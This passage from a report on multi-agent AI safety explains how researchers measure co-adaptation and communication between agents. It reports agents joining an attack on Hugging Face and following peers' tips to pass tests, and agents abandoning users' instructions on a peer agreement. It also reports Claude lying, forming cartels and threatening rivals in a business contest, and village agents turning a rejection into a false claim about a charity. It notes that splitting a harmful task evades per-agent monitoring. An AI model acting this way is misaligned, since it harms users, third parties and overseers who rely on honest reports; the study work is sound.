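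A group of agents can also do harm without any strategic pressure on its members. Anderson describes a case in which a hacking group split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless and gave them to separate Claude agents. No agent saw the whole plan, and each could refuse only what it recognised as harmful.

Adding agents to check each other helps less if they make the same mistakes. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) cites a study by McDonnell and colleagues of a three-agent system for sorting cases. Joint errors were 3.53 times as common as they would be if the agents erred independently. The agents agreed in 57.2% of the cases that went wrong, so their agreement was a poor sign that they were right.

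Anderson also predicts that groups of misbehaving agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than their members, because an agent that needs help with an ambitious goal has more reason to recruit than one with a modest goal it can often achieve alone. The July incident supports only part of this. Agents looked for others when they got stuck, but the group kept to the modest aim of passing its tests.

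### Harmful ideas that failed to spread

The fourth premise depends partly on how easily harmful behaviour passes between agents, and the experimental evidence on this is more reassuring. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried to create ideas that agents would adopt and pass on. Six agents worked on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One was given instructions to spread a belief, which it could do only by sending messages. A language model repeatedly rewrote these instructions, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

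Two of the beliefs, concern for whales and concern for the welfare of AI systems, were mostly benign. The others were that one country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate people. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file at the end clearly argued for the belief; having discussed the subject was not enough.

Concern for whales spread readily among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5, which began planning a project to record whale sounds. DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model adopted the belief in AI dominance, but Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Few agents adopted the belief when the first agent could reach only one other agent, which then had to convince the rest. A short warning about such ideas in an agent's instructions made it very unlikely to adopt them. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk "real but currently limited", and expect larger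 and more capable groups to put more strain on these protections.

Many agents probably joined the attack on Hugging Face partly because the message board offered help with tasks on which they were stuck. A peer's tip about how to pass a test is useful to an agent writing code, unlike a belief in AI dominance, which a well-trained model can also recognise as harmful. An agent warned about self-spreading ideas might still trust such a tip. Papadopoulos and colleagues also found that agents with no task or identity of their own were more susceptible, which suggests that having a task usually protects an agent. This protection may be weaker when the task is impossible and a message appears to offer a way to finish it.

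Anderson suggests that the weak spread in the experiment may be partly because ideas that would arise in real groups are hard to simulate. Anderson also mentions work by Weckbecker and colleagues on influence through subliminal associations, which would be much harder to filter because the messages don't state the idea.

Instructions may still do a lot to prevent incidents like the one in July. The agents in that incident ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's customers get. OpenAI later built a test and found that its usual product software and instructions could reduce attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The test measured how often models attack, but not how readily they follow each other.

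The experiment by Papadopoulos and colleagues weakens the claim that harmful patterns are common, at least for conspicuous ideologies among current models. But it doesn't justify testing agents only one at a time, because the researchers had to put agents in groups to learn how far the ideas would spread.

### What different rewards may teach

Developers increasingly train agents together, and Anderson expects the side effects to depend on what the training rewards.

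| Training | What earns a reward | Expected side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | The group's result, or carrying out another agent's request | Deferring to a group's goals, colluding, writing terse messages that people can't follow |
| Credit-sharing | The agent's judged contribution to a joint result | Free-riding, claiming credit for others' work, hiding one's own methods |
| Competitive | Doing better than other agents | Conflict, seeking power over rivals, refusing to give up a goal |

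The evidence for the three rows is uneven. For cooperative training, it is mainly OpenAI's explanation of the July incident. The effects of credit-sharing training are mostly predictions, though there is a small precedent in the restaurant agents, which stopped helping each other when each was rewarded for its own part. An agent that gets more reward by looking useful could go further and hide a good method to keep others from using it.

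The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison is for competitive training. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses, Claude lied, formed cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one for business tasks and one for resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared in Opus 4.8, which Anthropic trained without either. Because Anthropic removed both, the comparison doesn't show which was responsible.

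Adding a language model as a grader to penalise bad behaviour may not be enough. Anderson warns that if cheating a partner still earns more reward, training also favours cheating that the grader doesn't detect.

Correcting one side effect can also make another worse. OpenAI is building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions, which should make it harder for one agent's "GO" to override another's doubts. But an agent that learns to ignore its peers may keep fighting over a program when it should stop. The Mythos 5 agents that lost the contest between languages ended the conflict by abandoning their users' instructions because of an agreement with their peers. This required some of the same willingness to defer that helped the attack on Hugging Face grow. Training would have to reward an agent for checking whether the sender of a message has the authority to change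 its task, and for asking a person when it can't tell.

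## How researchers study agents that adapt to each other

When two agents' success rate rises during training, they may have become good at their task, or they may only have learned each other's habits. They may even be succeeding without using each other's messages. Researchers tell these cases apart by changing one thing, such as the partner or the message, and measuring how the success rate changes.

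### Do the agents work with strangers?

Cross-play pairs agents that did not train together. Suppose a researcher trains a restaurant seeker and a provider three times from scratch, then tests every seeker with every provider. The success rates in this table are invented.

| | Provider from run 1 | Provider from run 2 | Provider from run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seeker from run 1** | 90% | 35% | 20% |
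| **Seeker from run 2** | 41% | 88% | 28% |
| **Seeker from run 3** | 30% | 26% | 92% |

Each agent does well with the partner it trained with, so all six can do the task. Those three pairs average 90%, while the six pairs of strangers average 30%. The 60-point gap is a sign of co-adaptation. In general, if there are $S$ training runs and $J(i,j)$ is the score when the first agent from run $i$ meets the second agent from run $j$, the gap is

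$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i} J(i,i)\;-\;\frac{1}{S(S-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} J(i,j)$$

A small gap means little by itself, since agents that fail with every partner have one too.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used cross-play to study zero-shot coordination, which means working with an unfamiliar partner without practicing together. In their simplest example, two players each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pick the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. A pair that trains together settles on one of the nine and scores 1. Agents from different pairs have probably settled on different levers, so they match about one time in nine and average 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, which each can identify without having trained together.

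The training method Other-Play finds this lever by relabelling the levers at random for each agent. "The third lever" then means something different to each agent, so they can't learn to coordinate on that label.

Hu and colleagues also tried the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only limited hints. One agent trained by ordinary self-play used a colour hint to tell its partner to discard its first card, but an agent it had not trained with took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card. Agents trained this way averaged 23.97 with their training partners and 2.52 with unfamiliar partners. Relabelling the colours during training raised the score with unfamiliar partners to 15.32. Also training the agents to judge which cards were playable raised it to 22.07, and they still scored 24.06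 with their own partners.

The method works only if designers know which labels are interchangeable, as the colours are in Hanabi. Words such as "cheap" and "Italian" are not interchangeable in a conversation about restaurants.

Agents from separate runs of the same program might also be more compatible than agents from different teams, whose programs would differ. To check, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) wrote 22 versions of Other-Play and trained each eight times on another cooperative card game (*Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*). They discarded eleven versions whose agents played badly even with the partners they had trained with. Among the rest, agents from separate runs averaged 4.89 points together when they came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different versions. The usual test, which pairs agents from separate runs of the same program, therefore seems adequate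 for this method and game.

The check took 176 training runs of up to nine hours each on a graphics processor. Doing fewer runs to save money is risky. In one version, three of the eight runs produced noticeably weaker agents, and 18 of the 28 possible pairings included at least one of them.

### Language models as strangers

In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested language models on small games with no agreed conventions. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light without losing points, but the two have never agreed what it means. If strangers are equally likely to agree or disagree about its meaning, they average 0 points when Bob guesses. Alice can instead give up 5 points to remove the wall between Bob and the animal, so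 that he can guess correctly and the pair finishes with 5.

In one game, Gemini 3 Pro wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, but used the light to mean a cat. Its partner, GPT-5.2, took the light to mean a dog, calling this the "natural convention". As Alice, GPT-5.2 took the safe option of removing the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time after the researchers told it that its partner was a copy of itself. The rest of the time, it turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

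Giving both agents a short written rule against arbitrary signals made the models consistently remove the wall. The rule was too strict for other games, where the agents could have worked out a convention as they played but kept choosing the safe option.

In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) got much better results by asking newer models to write game-playing programs. Each model had two hours to write a program that would play well with unfamiliar programs, test it with a copy of the program and revise it. On one layout of the cooking game Overcooked V2, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with their own partners and 36 with unfamiliar ones, while Claude Opus 5's programs scored 198 and 197. On another layout, however, the Opus 5 programs' score fell from 209 with their own partners to 120 with unfamiliar ones. When the researchers instead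 asked for the best score with a copy of the program, the more capable models wrote programs with larger gaps between the two scores.

The finished programs played without consulting a model, so these results don't show that language models can converse well with strangers. The chance to test and revise probably also helped. In the cat and dog game, where the model chose each move itself, GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

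When studying conversation, researchers also need to test each pair of agents both ways, switching which agent takes which role or speaks first. *GPTNT* (2026) tested every pairing of models in a cooperative talking game and found that some models suited one role better than the other. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) had models solve mazes together and found that the result depended heavily on which model started the conversation.

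### Do the messages matter?

Even when agents that have not trained together succeed at a task, their messages may not have contributed. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguish two requirements for communication. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are related to what it observes or does. Positive listening means that messages change what the receiver does.

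One measure of signalling is the mutual information between a speaker's message $m$ and its own next action $a$:

$$I=\sum_{m,a}p(m,a)\,\ln\frac{p(m,a)}{p(m)\,p(a)}$$

The mutual information between a speaker's messages and its actions is 0 if the two are unrelated. It is ln 2, or about 0.69, if the speaker goes left and right equally often and always announces its choice.

Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on simple games whose payoffs changed every round. Both agents could see all the payoffs and exchange a symbol before acting. In the smallest games, the measure of how well messages predicted the speakers' actions was 0.20, so the messages carried information about what the speakers planned to do. The researchers then trained new agents but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the listener. The speakers' original messages still predicted their actions just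 as well, although no listener had received them.

This happened because the same network layers produced both the action and the message, so the two became related by accident. With separate networks for each, the measure fell to 0.03. Listeners also had little reason to use the messages, because they could already infer the other agent's likely action from the payoffs.

Lowe and colleagues measure listening by holding the listener's situation fixed, giving the listener each possible message in turn and calculating how much its choice of action changes. The change was negligible in about 89% of the smallest games and nearly all of the largest. Fixing the situation matters because a message's effects in different situations can cancel out. For example, if "left" should make a listener go left in half of all games and right in the other half, the message would seem to have no effect on average,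 even if the listener used it every time.

### Blocking, shuffling and replacing messages

The simplest way to test whether messages help agents is to block the messages and see whether the agents do worse. *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models* (2026) found that the result depends on what listeners can see for themselves. Agents chasing targets on a grid could see what they needed, and they made 1.12 captures per game with messages and 1.16 without. Agents solving mathematics problems could learn about another agent's solution only through a hint, and their accuracy fell by 5 to 13 points without it. The mathematics test without hints also removed the chance to revise an answer, so the missing hint may not account for the whole drop.

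Blocking messages can mislead researchers in another way. Lowe and colleagues warn that a neural network may fail simply because a blank message is unlike anything it was trained on. Sending an uninformative message in the usual format instead reduces this problem.

*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) compares how an agent acts after receiving a real message from other agents, a placebo or no message. Zhu generated the other agents' messages once and saved them, so that only their delivery varied. The receiving agent then chose whether to check a requirement before acting, act immediately or do nothing. In tasks where a safe option was already available but a requirement had not been met, the agent broke the rules in 21.4% of cases with the real message, 5.0% with a placebo and 1.0% with no message. About 4 percentage points of the increase therefore came from receiving any message, and about 16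 from the content of the real one.

In other tasks, the agent needed information from the message to act safely, and delivering the message raised safe completion by 74 points. The tasks were artificial and allowed only one action each, so these figures don't show how often messages cause harm in real use.

Researchers can also shuffle messages between conversations. Buscemi and colleagues did this with their records rather than live agents. They measured how strongly receivers' choices were related to the messages, then randomly reassigned whole message streams to other runs and measured again. A relationship that is much stronger in the real data than in the shuffled data is unlikely to be chance. But the messages and choices could still have a common cause, such as earlier moves that influenced both.

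Replacing an agent's incoming message with one from another conversation gives stronger evidence of whether the agent uses the message's content. Zhang and Emu (2026) ran this test in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* on models that exchange internal states instead of text. On competition mathematics problems, receiving a message raised a small model's score by 15 points. A message about a different problem raised it by 8.3 points, so only 6.7 points came from content specific to the problem.

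On school mathematics, the real message lowered the same model's score by one point. A message about a different problem lowered it by 6.2 points, so the relevant content must have been worth 5.2 points. Blocking the message alone would have shown only the one-point drop, not the larger loss and gain behind it. Zhang and Emu also had the receiver write a message to itself, to check whether a second agent added anything.

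The most precise replacement changes a single fact. In one test, *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) swaps an entry in the sender's table and checks whether the receiver's answer changes to match. This works only when researchers know which fact should determine the answer, which is rarely so clear in a negotiation.

### Did the group do well?

A group's score is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Anthropic compared its listener in the lying-scout experiment with a simple averaging rule and with a listener that knew who was lying. If a naive rule scores $N$, an all-knowing one scores $K$ and the group scores $G$, the group has achieved this share of the possible improvement:

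$$\frac{G-N}{K-N}$$

Suppose the naive rule is right 60% of the time, the all-knowing rule 90% and the group 75%. The group has then achieved half of the possible improvement over the naive rule. If the naive rule had been right 74% of the time, the group would have achieved only one-sixteenth of the possible improvement.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) placed teams of language agents in a survival game where they gather materials, craft tools and fight. Some jobs require several agents to act at the same moment, or one to finish what another has started. The researchers also wrote a policy that could see the whole game. In a task this complex, even a policy with full information may not be the best possible, so they treat its score as a reference point rather than an upper limit. They also compared the language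 agents with agents trained for a billion steps and with a team of three people.

At the hardest setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the available reward for coordination without any training on the game, while the trained agents earned 17.6%. Counting all rewards, Gemini earned 15.4%. The human team earned 22.1% in only 455 of the 10,000 possible steps, but its three players were among the paper's authors and played this setting only once.

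GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the reward for ordinary progress but only 4.2% of the separate reward for coordination, less than a much smaller model earned. Teams that mixed models made more ordinary progress than teams that used a single model, but they coordinated less well.

Researchers also compare groups with a single agent that has everything the group knows. In hidden-profile tasks, such an agent did much better than most groups, though it may have had an extra advantage if it received the facts already combined. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) therefore gave one agent both partners' private information in the same incomplete form the partners would have seen, so it had to merge the two views but didn't have to talk to anyone. Across eleven models, working with a partner accounted for 80% to 86% of the total loss, and merging the views accounted for the rest.

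### Are artificial partners like people?

Tests with unfamiliar partners usually use other programs because testing with people is expensive. The Hanabi experiment shows that the results can be misleading. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club to play with two of the agents. The ordinary self-play agent had averaged 20.99 points with agents from other runs of the same training, but it averaged 9.15 with people. The Other-Play agent averaged 15.75 with people and outscored the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks. The players knew the game but weren't experts, and each played only one game with each agent.

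As substitutes for human partners, Chirra and colleagues used bots trained on records of people playing Hanabi and a bot that follows written conventions used by a community of players. The table gives average scores for some of their two-player agents.

| Agent | With its own partner | With strangers trained the same way | With bots trained on human games | With the bot that follows human conventions |
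|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 24.5 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play that rewards varied choices | 24.5 | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Program by Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| The same, with the conventions supplied | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Self-play that also imitates such a program | 24.3 | 24.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |

The second row shows that agents can do well in cross-play and still coordinate poorly with humanlike partners. Rewarding varied choices almost eliminated the gap in performance between familiar partners and strangers, yet these agents did worse than ordinary self-play agents when paired with bots trained on human games. The bots only approximate people, and Chirra and colleagues say their results are not evidence of effective coordination with people in real settings.

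*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compared more than 20 models with people in games where players succeed by picking the same option without communicating. The models often matched or outperformed people, but they consistently failed when the obvious choice depended on common sense about numbers or on what stands out to people in a particular culture.

This is another reason to be careful with simulated users. A model that plays a customer may sound natural but make different assumptions than a real customer would about what the other side will find obvious. Suh and colleagues used a more demanding test by having people compare assistants trained with different simulated users. This test requires human participants, but it measures what designers need to know, which is how the simulated user affects the assistant. It doesn't show that the simulated user behaves like a person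 in other ways.

### A laboratory for two learners

Many of these tests require running the same conversation repeatedly with one part changed. Plato, a toolkit that Uber released in 2019, lets researchers do this with agents that learn while they talk. Khatri, Papangelis and Wang (2019) report in *Introducing the Plato Research Dialogue System* that Uber's researchers used Plato to train the restaurant agents.

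*Plato Dialogue System* (Papangelis, Namazifar and colleagues, 2020) describes Plato, a system with four main parts. The first defines the dialogue acts and states, and the second holds the ontology and database. The third contains the agents, each with its own role and components. The fourth, the controller, starts the agents, passes each one's output to the other and keeps statistics. A researcher can set up a new domain by supplying a spreadsheet. For example, Plato can create both the database and the slots from a list of flowers with columns for type, colour, price and occasion.

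During a conversation, each agent records its states, actions, sentences and rewards. At the end, or at chosen intervals, it passes this record to its components, and each component trains on the parts it needs. A settings file determines whether both agents learn at once or take turns, as Liu and Lane's agents did.

Plato's agents can exchange dialogue acts, text or speech, so a researcher can repeat an experiment with and without language errors. Plato also includes a rule-based simulated user with settings for its patience and how often it confuses a slot. The settings file specifies which trained model each component loads, so a researcher can set up cross-play just by loading a seeker from one training run and a provider from another.

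The 2019 version of Plato could connect only two agents at a time. Plato also organises training into separate conversations, which suits restaurant bookings but not a group of agents that share files and work together for weeks.

### From conversations to shared worlds

The AI Village, a project by the research initiative AI Digest, is a longer-running environment. Kozobarich’s *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes its growth from four agents working two hours a day to 27 working eight hours a day. Each agent has its own computer and memory file, and the agents communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. They usually work on each goal for one to three weeks.

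In one project, the agents built a website to help people check whether they qualified for benefits. The charity Heifer International sent them a polite and probably automatic rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that their tool was useful and repeated it in later messages. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. Researchers who tested only one conversation might have noticed the first misreading, but not how it grew into a false claim about a real organisation.

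Researchers can't tell from the village what caused the exaggeration. The agents' memory files keep conclusions but often lose the doubts about them, and agents tend to treat agreement as evidence. Either could explain it, as could the habits of particular models. Kozobarich calls the village a field site, not a controlled experiment. To find the cause, researchers would have to restart copies of the village from the same day with a change such as better memory, but running 27 agents for weeks is expensive even once.

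Controlled experiments with many runs can still miss rare events. If an outcome never occurs in $n$ independent runs, its true rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at the 95% confidence level. Anthropic ran its program-rewriting experiment 120 times for each model, so an outcome that never appeared for a model could still occur in up to about 2.5% of its runs. Adding agents to each run doesn't increase the number of independent runs, because the agents influence each other. Three weeks in a village of 27 agents therefore count as one run when estimating how often a whole group goes wrong.

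Developers also do little testing of groups of agents before releasing a model. Anderson found in August 2026 that the only such tests in developers' published reports on their models were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. Monitoring after release often covers only one agent at a time. Anderson cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that checking each agent's record separately fails when someone has divided a harmful task among several agents.
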